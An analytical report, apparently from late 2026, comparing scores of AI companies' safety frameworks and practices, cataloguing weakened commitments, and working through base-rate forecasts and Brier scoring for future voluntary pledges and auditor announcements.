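About 60% of the Seoul signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025, but that figure doesn't measure the frameworks' quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, posted that month by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it supervises the whole process. Each framework gets a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and firm wording ("we will") scores higher than optional wording ("we may consider").

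In SaferAI's assessment, Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI chose a demanding standard and accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The team then calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion. Those practices include G42's committee of managers responsible for risk, which scored 90%, and Anthropic's dedicated safety officer, which scored 75%.

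This is probably the study's most useful result, because it counters the complaint that the standard is impossible. Each of those practices already appears in at least one AI company's written commitments. Making a written promise is easy, though, especially for a company whose models are too weak to trigger it. Companies outside the five leading developers hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI also discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, so some of the best practices in the comparison may reflect SaferAI's own advice.

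The gap is widest in governance, where a company that copied the best practices would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies could adopt them without inventing anything. Analysing risk is harder, and copying the best practices there would give only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to define an acceptable level of risk from a frontier model.

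All twelve companies scored zero on one criterion because none had promised in its framework to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Anthropic later agreed that it can't veto METR's findings, which partly meets this criterion, but a score based on frameworks wouldn't reflect that agreement.

### Grading companies as a whole

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than promises. Seven independent experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The indicators include tests for dangerous abilities, scores on safety benchmarks, protection of whistleblowers, military work and plans for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0.

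Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI followed with 2.28, which is a C in the results table and a C+ in the text. The C is more consistent, because the table rounds all the other scores down. Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D+. Z.ai (which signed at Seoul as Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The grades usefully summarize expert opinion, but they partly reflect what the institute wants from companies. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company could do neither and still keep every promise it had made.

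### Why the three scores can't be compared

The table shows the companies that appear in at least two of the three studies.

| Company | White House promises, to December 2024 | Framework wording, 2025 | Overall practice, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
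| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |

Wang's team gave a full point for meeting a minimum standard, while SaferAI compared a policy with practice in the nuclear industry, so OpenAI's fall from 83% to 33% doesn't show that it got worse. SaferAI also takes each framework at face value, so a company could score well there and still do badly on an assessment of its conduct. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its tests, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The missing card didn't lower xAI's SaferAI score.

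Whether Meta scores above Google DeepMind depends on the measure. Meta is one point ahead on wording, because its framework is more explicit about how a model could cause a catastrophe, but well behind on overall practice. Averaging the columns would hide this difference.

OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in all three studies. This is weaker evidence that they are the most careful than it seems, because all three studies rely heavily on what companies publish, and these two publish a lot. The institute also took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, although its own reviewers did the grading.

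### Promises that companies weakened or withdrew

Scores taken on one date can't show that a company promised more the year before. The next table lists the clearest cases of weakened promises and late or missing safety reports. A dagger (†) marks a row with details that need checking against the company's own pages before use.

| Date | Company | What happened | The company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
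| May 2024† | OpenAI | Broke up the team to which it had promised 20% of its computing power | Other teams would continue the work |
| March 2025† | Google | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card | The first release was experimental |
| April 2025† | OpenAI | Released GPT-4.1 without a safety report | It was not a frontier model |
| April 2025† | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without them | It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and announce the adjustment |
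| July 2025† | xAI | Released Grok 4 without a model card, which followed in August | An adviser said the company had tested for dangerous abilities |
| August 2025 | xAI | Dropped a promise of outside tests of its safeguards | Not established |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Allowed itself to justify a release by comparing its risk with competitors' | It assesses risk "holistically" |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Removed its promise to pause on its own | A lone pause could leave the world less safe |

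Anthropic had called its policy a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the promise to stop even if other developers did not. According to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on its competitors.

The February change turned an existing exception to the promise into the general rule. SaferAI quotes the clause from the previous version, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

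Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, and a pause by one company might achieve little. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise and took credit for it. A promise to stop is valuable mainly because it holds when a company has strong reasons to continue, and competition is the most predictable of those reasons. Anthropic deserves credit for explaining itself. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* contrasts Anthropic's extensive public reasoning with revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind that lacked a clear justification.

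One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates don't support this very well, because OpenAI's clause about competitors came ten months before the retreat and Google DeepMind's came five months before it. Rost argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the market gives others a reason to follow. This fits the order of events better if Anthropic is counted as one of the followers, but the order alone can't show that any company copied another.

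By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three would act only if several well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None promised to go first. A coder should record these statements as new conditional positions, not as a renewal of the promise Anthropic withdrew.

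In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI much more intelligent than people. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. In August 2024 Sam Altman described the commitment as at least 20% for safety efforts across the company.

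Altman's version sounds bigger but is easier to meet, because "safety efforts" can include work the company needs for its products anyway. The original promise was also smaller than many people assumed, since it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that total must be a small part of what it has now. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still deliver the full amount, but outsiders couldn't tell without published figures. The fairest entry is "redefined, not yet due, reported shortfall".

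OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Whether this broke its White House commitment depends on the ambiguous phrase "current industry frontier". If the phrase means the frontier of July 2023, GPT-4.1 needed a report because it was better than GPT-4. If it means the frontier at the time of release, OpenAI's defence that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model holds. Google's defence that its Gemini model was "experimental" is weaker, because the public could use the model and could have been harmed by it. However, the pledge set no deadline for reports, so it is fairer to record Google's report as late than to record the pledge as broken.

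The case against xAI is stronger because it had promised to share its test results, so running the tests privately would not have kept the promise. Its draft framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, published the next month, no longer contained them. The final version also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that xAI "may" do so. SaferAI points out that revisions like these don't necessarily mean a company's internal practice has changed, and xAI's might not have. But a company that removes a threshold after its model has crossed it should at least explain why.

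Google DeepMind's September revision made some promises harder to check without clearly withdrawing them. The earlier framework gave doubling the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, while the new one refers only to a substantial acceleration over historical rates. The revision also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so anyone checking whether the responsible body reviewed a model must first find out which body that is.

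### What happened when the chemical industry tried this

None of this evidence shows whether making a promise changes what a company does. One of the best-studied comparisons comes from the chemical industry. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the Canadian chemical producers' association created Responsible Care, a programme covering issues such as pollution and plant safety. The American industry's main trade association adopted it in 1988, with its own codes. Members had to adopt the codes, but in the programme's early years no outsider verified that they did, and the association didn't expel companies that fell short.

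King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used a federal register to which plants must report their toxic releases whether or not their owners are members. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and the study found some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

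The AI commitments share that weakness, and also leave companies to interpret their own promises. The result is therefore a good reason not to treat a signature as evidence of safer conduct, but it doesn't show that the AI commitments have failed. Responsible Care covered many companies that the public had never heard of, so a member that did nothing could easily go unnoticed. Reporters and researchers watch OpenAI and Anthropic far more closely. The chemical association also later required outside certification, which suggests that a voluntary programme can gain some enforcement over time.

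A similar study of AI would be difficult because there is no agreed unit for the risk from a model, whereas regulators can measure toxic releases by weight. There are also few comparable companies that didn't sign, since nearly every leading Western developer signed at least one set of commitments. Wang's team found that the July 2023 signatories had an average score of 69% and the September group 45%, but the team suspects that the commitments already suited the earlier group's business better. Without scores from before the signing, researchers can't attribute the gap to the commitments.

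The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a very rough comparison of companies without a published framework. Z.ai and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and scored 0.88 and 0.33. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign, and scored 0.87 and 0.47. Four companies are far too few to measure an effect, and Mistral works under different laws from the other three, but signing without publishing a framework doesn't seem to have gone with a higher grade.

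## Forecasting the next commitment and judging the result

A forecast of the next commitment takes six steps, in this order:

1. Write the question so that two strangers would settle it the same way.
2. Choose a reference class, meaning past cases that resemble the one in question.
3. Calculate a base rate from those cases.
4. Adjust it for what is different now.
5. State a probability, along with the assumption it depends on most.
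6. Score the forecast when the outcome is known.

Only the third step involves much mathematics, but the first two often change the answer more. The probabilities below are this report's own unless they come from a named forecasting site.

### Writing a question that someone can settle

The December milestones suggest an obvious question, "Will all six signatories of the Accord hire an auditor by 31 December 2026?" But the companies don't have to announce the hire, so outsiders might never be able to answer it. This version is better:

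> Will each of the six signatories have publicly named at least one outside organisation that audits or evaluates its safety controls by the end of 31 December 2026, Washington time? Statements by the company, the White House or the outside organisation count, including statements from before December. Announcing an auditor without naming it doesn't count. SpaceX and xAI count as one company. If nobody can produce a statement for one of the six by 14 January 2027, the answer is No.

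Each clause settles a possible dispute in advance. The last clause matters most because without it, a question about a company that says nothing could stay open indefinitely.

The words "audits or evaluates" follow the Accord's "auditor or evaluator". Someone working from a summary could easily get this wrong. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists only "third-party auditors" in that layer, while Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) also mentions third-party evaluations. A resolver relying on the Baker Botts summary might reject METR's work at Anthropic, so the question should quote the Accord itself.

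Forecasting sites have asked about developers' conduct for several years. Most of the examples below come from Metaculus, which combines the forecasts of volunteers.

| Question, shortened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind create a board risk committee before 2025? | Not established | OpenAI yes, the other two no |
| Will any of the three practise emergency response plans before 2025? | 0.1% each in December 2024 | Not established |
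| Will one of the three announce a pause of all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026? | 5% in October 2024, 0.1% a year later | No such announcement found |
| Will three or more frontier laboratories jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026? | 10% in mid-2025 | No such pledge in the record |
| Will a leading laboratory have no internal safety team in 2026? | 64% in September 2025 | Yes |
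| Will the chief executive of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet commit to specific limits on AI autonomy before 2027? | 15% in September 2025, later 10% | Open |

The wording of Metaculus' *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* worked well because each company had its own answer and companies normally announce new board committees. Metaculus' *Will the listed AI companies/labs practice implementing emergency response plans* had a worse subject, because a company can hold a drill in private. The 20 forecasters gave Google DeepMind a 0.1% chance, probably because they expected that nobody would find public evidence of a drill. They can hardly have been 99.9% sure that it had never held one, so their forecast was mostly about disclosure.

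A question's title can also mislead. In October 2025, a list beside a question by jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) showed forecasts for "Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior before 2026?" The forecasts were 20% for Google DeepMind, 4% for Microsoft and 3% for xAI. Any company that tests its own models would satisfy the title as written, so the full criteria must have been much narrower. It would have been badly wrong to quote the 20% as the chance that Google would test its models for danger.

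The pause question has unusually clear criteria. In the copy on the play-money market Manifold, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a pause of any length counted if it covered *all* training runs above some size and the company cited safety. In August 2026, eight months after the deadline, The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI had paused frontier reinforcement learning. If the question had run for another year, forecasters would probably have argued about whether pausing one kind of training was enough.

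The question about limits on autonomy may still cause such an argument. The Accord includes controls meant to stop models from getting into outside systems. The person who resolves the question will have to decide whether those controls are a "specific" limit on autonomy, and whether a company's signature counts as its chief executive's commitment.

### The chance of another joint pledge

Suppose joint pledges occur independently at a constant rate of λ a year. Divide the next t years into m short slices, each with a chance of about λt/m of containing a pledge. The chance that every slice is empty is (1 − λt/m)^m, which approaches e^(−λt) as the slices get shorter. Therefore

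P(at least one in time t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

The default count includes eight joint pledges in the 3.93 years to 4 December 2026, or 2.04 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 12 months is 1 − e^(−2.04), or 87%.

That figure covers every kind of round in the default count, including Apple adding its signature to an old text. Someone who asks about "a new joint pledge" may mean something more substantial.

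| What counts | Past events | Chance of at least one in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Every round in the default count | 8 | 87% |
| Signed rounds that cover severe risks (leaves out Bletchley, Munich and the pledge on abusive images) | 5 | 72% |
| The same, but only when the text is new (July 2023, Seoul and the Accord) | 3 | 53% |

All these figures treat the rate as known, although eight events can't determine it precisely. One remedy is to spread belief over many possible rates. A Gamma(α, β) distribution is convenient for this. Its density is proportional to λ^(α−1)·e^(−βλ), and it amounts to having already seen roughly α events in β years. Observing n events in time T multiplies the density by λⁿ·e^(−λT), so the result is another Gamma distribution, with α + n in place of α and β + T in place of β. Averaging the chance of no event, e^(−λt), over that distribution gives

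P(none in time t) = ((β + T) / (β + T + t))^(α + n)

With α = 1 and β = 1, as if the forecaster had started with one pledge in one year, the chance of no new pledges in the next 12 months is (4.93 / 5.93)^9, or 19%, so the chance of at least one is 81%.

| Data used | Pledges | Years | Constant rate | Uncertain rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to 4 December 2026 | 8 | 3.93 | 87% | 81% |
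| January 2025 to 4 December 2026 | 1 | 1.92 | 41% | 44% |
| 2026 alone | 1 | 0.93 | 66% | 57% |

Using 2026 alone lowers the estimate from 81% to 57%. Including 2025 as well lowers it further, because that year had no joint pledges. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which years count as recent, and a forecaster ought to choose them before seeing the results.

The starting assumption also matters more when there is less data. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, a common choice for assuming as little as possible, the whole record gives 85% (a change of four percentage points) and 2026 alone gives 67% (a change of ten).

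Neither formula allows for clustering. A cruder method that does is to count how many of the 365-day periods in the record contain a joint pledge. There are 1,070 such periods, one starting each day, and 64% contain at least one. The periods overlap heavily, so they provide far less evidence than 1,070 independent periods would, but the result suggests that 81% is probably too high.

The Accord's signatories agreed to keep meeting about standards, and several large companies haven't signed, so another signature like Apple's could come at any time. According to Crowell & Moring, the White House task force is to publish a report on AI's risks within 120 days. If the 120 days began with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027, and its publication would be a natural occasion for a new text.

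On the other hand, the White House has just obtained a pledge and may prefer to spend 2027 carrying it out. Companies may also have become more careful about promises, since being investigated for past public statements gives a company some reason to avoid making more. Baker Botts describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation into possible deceptive practices by AI companies, and the commission's chairman is a vice chair of the same task force.

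Another round of voluntary commitments of any kind by 4 December 2027 seems about 70% likely, with a plausible range of 55% to 80%. A new signed text on severe risks seems less likely, at 45%. Both estimates assume that the White House stays interested in collecting voluntary promises.

### Will all six companies name an auditor by 31 December?

For a promise with a due date, the better reference class is what companies did at their last shared deadline, the Paris summit, since a constant rate is no use in that case. Of the 15 Seoul signatories that still had no safety framework as the summit approached, seven (47%) published one within about four weeks of it.

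The Accord's signatories have a better record than that. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so the forecast depends on Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, none of which seems to have named an auditor by 4 December. Google published its framework early, and the other three (counting SpaceX as xAI) published theirs around the Paris deadline. Three successes in three cases don't justify certainty, but Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the record, puts the chance of another success at (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80%.

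At Seoul, however, the companies had promised to publish something. In December 2026 they agreed only to hire an auditor, so the 80% has to be multiplied by the chance that a company also names its auditor in time. There is no past case from which to estimate this chance. The companies have little reason to hide an auditor's name, but they have only 27 days, including Christmas, and contracts may still be unsigned. A guess of one half gives each company a 40% chance.

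The chance that all four companies name an auditor would be 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, only if their decisions were independent. They aren't, because the White House might publish all the names itself or ask the companies to announce them together, and either would settle several cases at once.

Suppose a coordinated announcement is possible, and each company would have a 90% chance of being included in it. To keep each company's overall chance at 40%, its chance without coordination must be below 40%.

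| Chance of a coordinated announcement | Each company's chance without one | All four name an auditor | At least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 40% | 2.6% | 87% |
| 10% | 34% | 8% | 83% |
| 25% | 23% | 17% | 74% |

Each company has a 40% chance of acting in every row, but the chance that all four act is six times as high in the last row as in the first. A forecaster who assumes independence will underestimate the chance that all four act and overestimate the chance that at least one does.

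Anthropic and OpenAI should already count as having named evaluators, because both have linked their evaluators to the Accord, Anthropic in its October announcement and OpenAI in its November one. A strict resolver could object that OpenAI's assessors examine selected projects rather than the company's controls in general, so 95% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that both count.

Multiplying by 0.95 gives a range from 2% to 16%. A reasonable forecast is 7%, based on a 10% chance of coordination. That chance is low mainly because a government that wants to announce that everyone met a 31 December deadline will probably do so in January.

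If the question accepted only an "auditor" in the strict sense, Anthropic and OpenAI would also have to name someone new within four weeks, and 2% would be on the high side. Desai complains that the Accord doesn't specify who may do the work, and this gap is therefore a problem for forecasters too.

A No would not prove that the companies broke their promise. If each of the four independently has an 80% chance of hiring an auditor in time, there is a 41% chance that all four will. The 7% is low because naming the auditor is optional.

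### Will Google announce embedded evaluators by 30 June 2027?

Google doesn't seem to have promised embedded evaluators, although it took part in METR's pilot review in early 2026. For this question, any public promise that staff of an outside organisation will work inside Google or Google DeepMind with access to internal systems counts, even if it doesn't name the organisation.

The closest precedent is how rivals reacted to Anthropic's first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed after 90 days and Google DeepMind after 241, while Meta, Nvidia and xAI took about 500 days and had a deadline to meet. This time OpenAI followed on the same day. If Google again took 241 days, its promise would come on 11 May 2027, seven weeks before the question closes. If it took about 500 days, like the other three, the promise would come in early 2028.

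By 30 June 2027, 291 days will have passed since Anthropic's pledge. In the 291 days after Anthropic's first framework, one of the four companies other than OpenAI followed. That gives a base rate of 25%, which is only a rough starting point because it comes from a single episode and four companies.

Several things make Google more likely to act than this suggests. Two rivals have already acted, the Accord obliges Google to find an outside assessor anyway, and a suitable firm, Accenture, is available. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Google's head of AI, Demis Hassabis, is also sympathetic. Infobae's *Google pide un marco regulatorio global para prevenir desastres* (2026) reports that he thought Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction,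 though details remained to be settled.

But Hassabis has a different plan for outside oversight. He wants an American standards body, perhaps modelled on FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulatory organisation. It would define which models count as frontier and coordinate tests with federal agencies and national laboratories. Google DeepMind has also been working on ways to test models without opening up the company. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in proprietary benchmarks. A company that believes in these alternatives may see no need to have outsiders working in its offices.

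An estimate of 40% seems reasonable, with a range of 25% to 55%. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about whether Google will meet its duty under the Accord with embedded evaluators or with an ordinary audit firm that leaves after its checks.

The probability that evaluators will have started by 30 June is lower. Google would have to make its promise at least 33 days before then, assuming a start as quick as Anthropic's. If the promise is equally likely on any of the 208 days from 4 December to 30 June, the probability is 40% × 175/208, or 34%. Using the 65 days that OpenAI took to announce its agreements instead gives 28%.

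The probability that at least one developer without embedded evaluators will promise them is higher. Microsoft is one candidate, since its chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea, although AFP reports that he warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Nvidia looks less likely because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that a company shouldn't release a product if it isn't confident the product is safe, which leaves the judgment with the company.

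Suppose Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX each have a 15% chance of making the promise. If all six companies decided independently, the chance of at least one promise would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.85⁵, or 73%. But they will react to the same politics and watch one another, so, as with the auditors, the true figure should be lower. A sensible estimate would be about 60% to 65%.

### Scoring a forecast

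The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If the six companies don't all name an auditor in time, the 7% forecast scores 0.07², or 0.0049. If they do, it scores 0.93², or about 0.86. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but states q, the expected score is

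p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected score is lowest when q = p. A forecast above or below p raises the expected score by (q − p)².

One question isn't enough to tell who forecasts well. The forecast on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* was 5% in October 2024, and the forecast on Manifold's copy was 12% the following January. None of the three companies seems to have announced such a pause by the deadline. If the answer is no, the squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.0144. Both look excellent, but so does any low forecast of something that doesn't happen.

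If the true chance were 5%, a forecaster who says 5% would beat one who says 12% by only 0.0049 per question on average, while luck would move the difference on a single question by about 0.03. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 150 independent questions. Nobody has that many about AI commitments, so forecasters who want to know how good they are would need to include questions on other subjects.

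The chance that something happens by a deadline naturally shrinks as the deadline approaches. At a constant rate, 5% with 15 months left becomes about 2% with six months left and 1.2% with three and a half. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) shows 2.5% in mid-2025, close to the constant-rate figure. By September it had fallen to 0.3%, much lower than the passing of time explains, so forecasters must have become more doubtful for other reasons. Each update is still a forecast of the same event, so counting them all as separate successes would make the record look better than it is.

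### A back-test from 2025

A back-test applies a method to an earlier date, using only what was known then, and scores the result. The table shows back-tests of the Gamma formula with α = 1 and β = 1 from the start and the end of 2025. One version uses the whole record up to the cut-off, and the other uses only the latest year.

| Cut-off | Question | Whole record | Latest year only | Outcome | Brier scores |
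|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | Any joint pledge in 2025? | 90% | 87% | No | 0.81 and 0.75 |
| 31 December 2025 | Any joint pledge in 2026? | 83% | 33% | Yes | 0.03 and 0.44 |

Forecasts based on the whole record score 0.42 on average, and those based on the latest year alone score 0.60. Both are worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Two questions are far too few to reject either method, but the difference between them makes sense. The latest-year forecasts missed both changes, from busy to quiet and back again. The whole-record forecasts missed only the first, because one quiet year barely changed them.

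The first outcome also depends on whether the count includes texts like the EU Code of Practice of July 2025, which the default count leaves out. If a forecaster in January 2025 had forgotten to exclude such texts, the outcome would have been yes, and the 90% forecast would have scored 0.01 instead of 0.81.

Frameworks are a more encouraging test. Five companies published their first framework in the two years to the end of 2024. From that, the same formula gives a 27% chance that another company would publish one in January or February 2025. Seven did, so the forecast scores 0.53. But *The current state of RSPs*, a reference post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had already noted that several companies had committed to publish such policies by February. Anyone who read it had good grounds for a forecast of 90% or more, which would have scored 0.01 or lower.

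That 90% comes from someone who knows what happened, which gives them an unfair advantage. Only a mechanical rule can be back-tested fairly, and even then the person choosing the rule may remember which ones would have worked. The best protection is to write down forecasts now, with their reasons, and not change them later.

### How these forecasts go wrong

The easiest mistake to make is to assume that a burst of commitments will continue at the same rate. In the eight months before 1 September 2025, seven companies published their first framework. At that rate, the chance of another by the end of the year was 97%. None came, and METR still listed the same twelve companies in December. A forecaster who keeps making this mistake will produce a series of very confident forecasts that are all wrong in the same direction. The forecaster can catch it earlier by removing every event that shared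 a deadline and recalculating the rate. If the rate falls sharply, the original rate didn't reflect independent decisions.

Extrapolating from late 2026 would repeat the same error. Within 17 days, Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged embedded evaluators, and six companies signed the Accord. Three announcements in 17 days works out to 64 a year, which is not a credible forecast for 2027.

Counting repetitions as new commitments is harder to notice because every item looks like news. Outside checks on Anthropic made news five times in the 12 weeks from 12 September, but at most two of those events, the pledge of embedded evaluators and the Accord, were new promises. More such news will follow, since Anthropic was already in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face, and OpenAI called its November agreements a first phase. A forecaster who counts each new evaluator as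 a new commitment will see a rising trend, and will keep marking forecasts of that trend as correct if they also resolve the questions. The warning sign is that announcements increase while the number of distinct promises stays the same. Two coders working separately would usually notice this quickly.

A forecast that confuses making a promise with starting to carry it out can seem correct too early. For instance, a forecast that OpenAI would "have" embedded evaluators by the end of 2026 could seem correct as soon as Altman made his pledge. Zvi hopes that the November programme will lead to the access Altman promised. If it does, the forecast may still come true, but later than predicted. When people argue about whether a forecast has come true, the question probably combined a promise with its fulfilment. The usual remedy is to ask a separate question about each stage, with its own deadline.

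Laws cause a different problem because they can end the process a forecaster is measuring. The Illinois audit duty will do this for large developers in 2028, and federal rules could do it sooner. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes OpenAI's June 2026 plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. A bipartisan draft bill appeared the same week.

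A forecaster can account for a possible law by estimating its probability separately. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of volunteering for audits if no law is coming, but only a 10% chance if Congress passes one first, since it would then just comply. If the chance of such a law is 20%, the chance of a voluntary promise is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%, compared with 60% if the forecaster ignored the law.

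The sign of this mistake is that voluntary promises fall while more companies do what they used to promise. The forecaster can check for it by counting audits as well as announcements. If audits keep increasing after the announcements stop, companies are still interested in outside checks, but the old base rate no longer applies.
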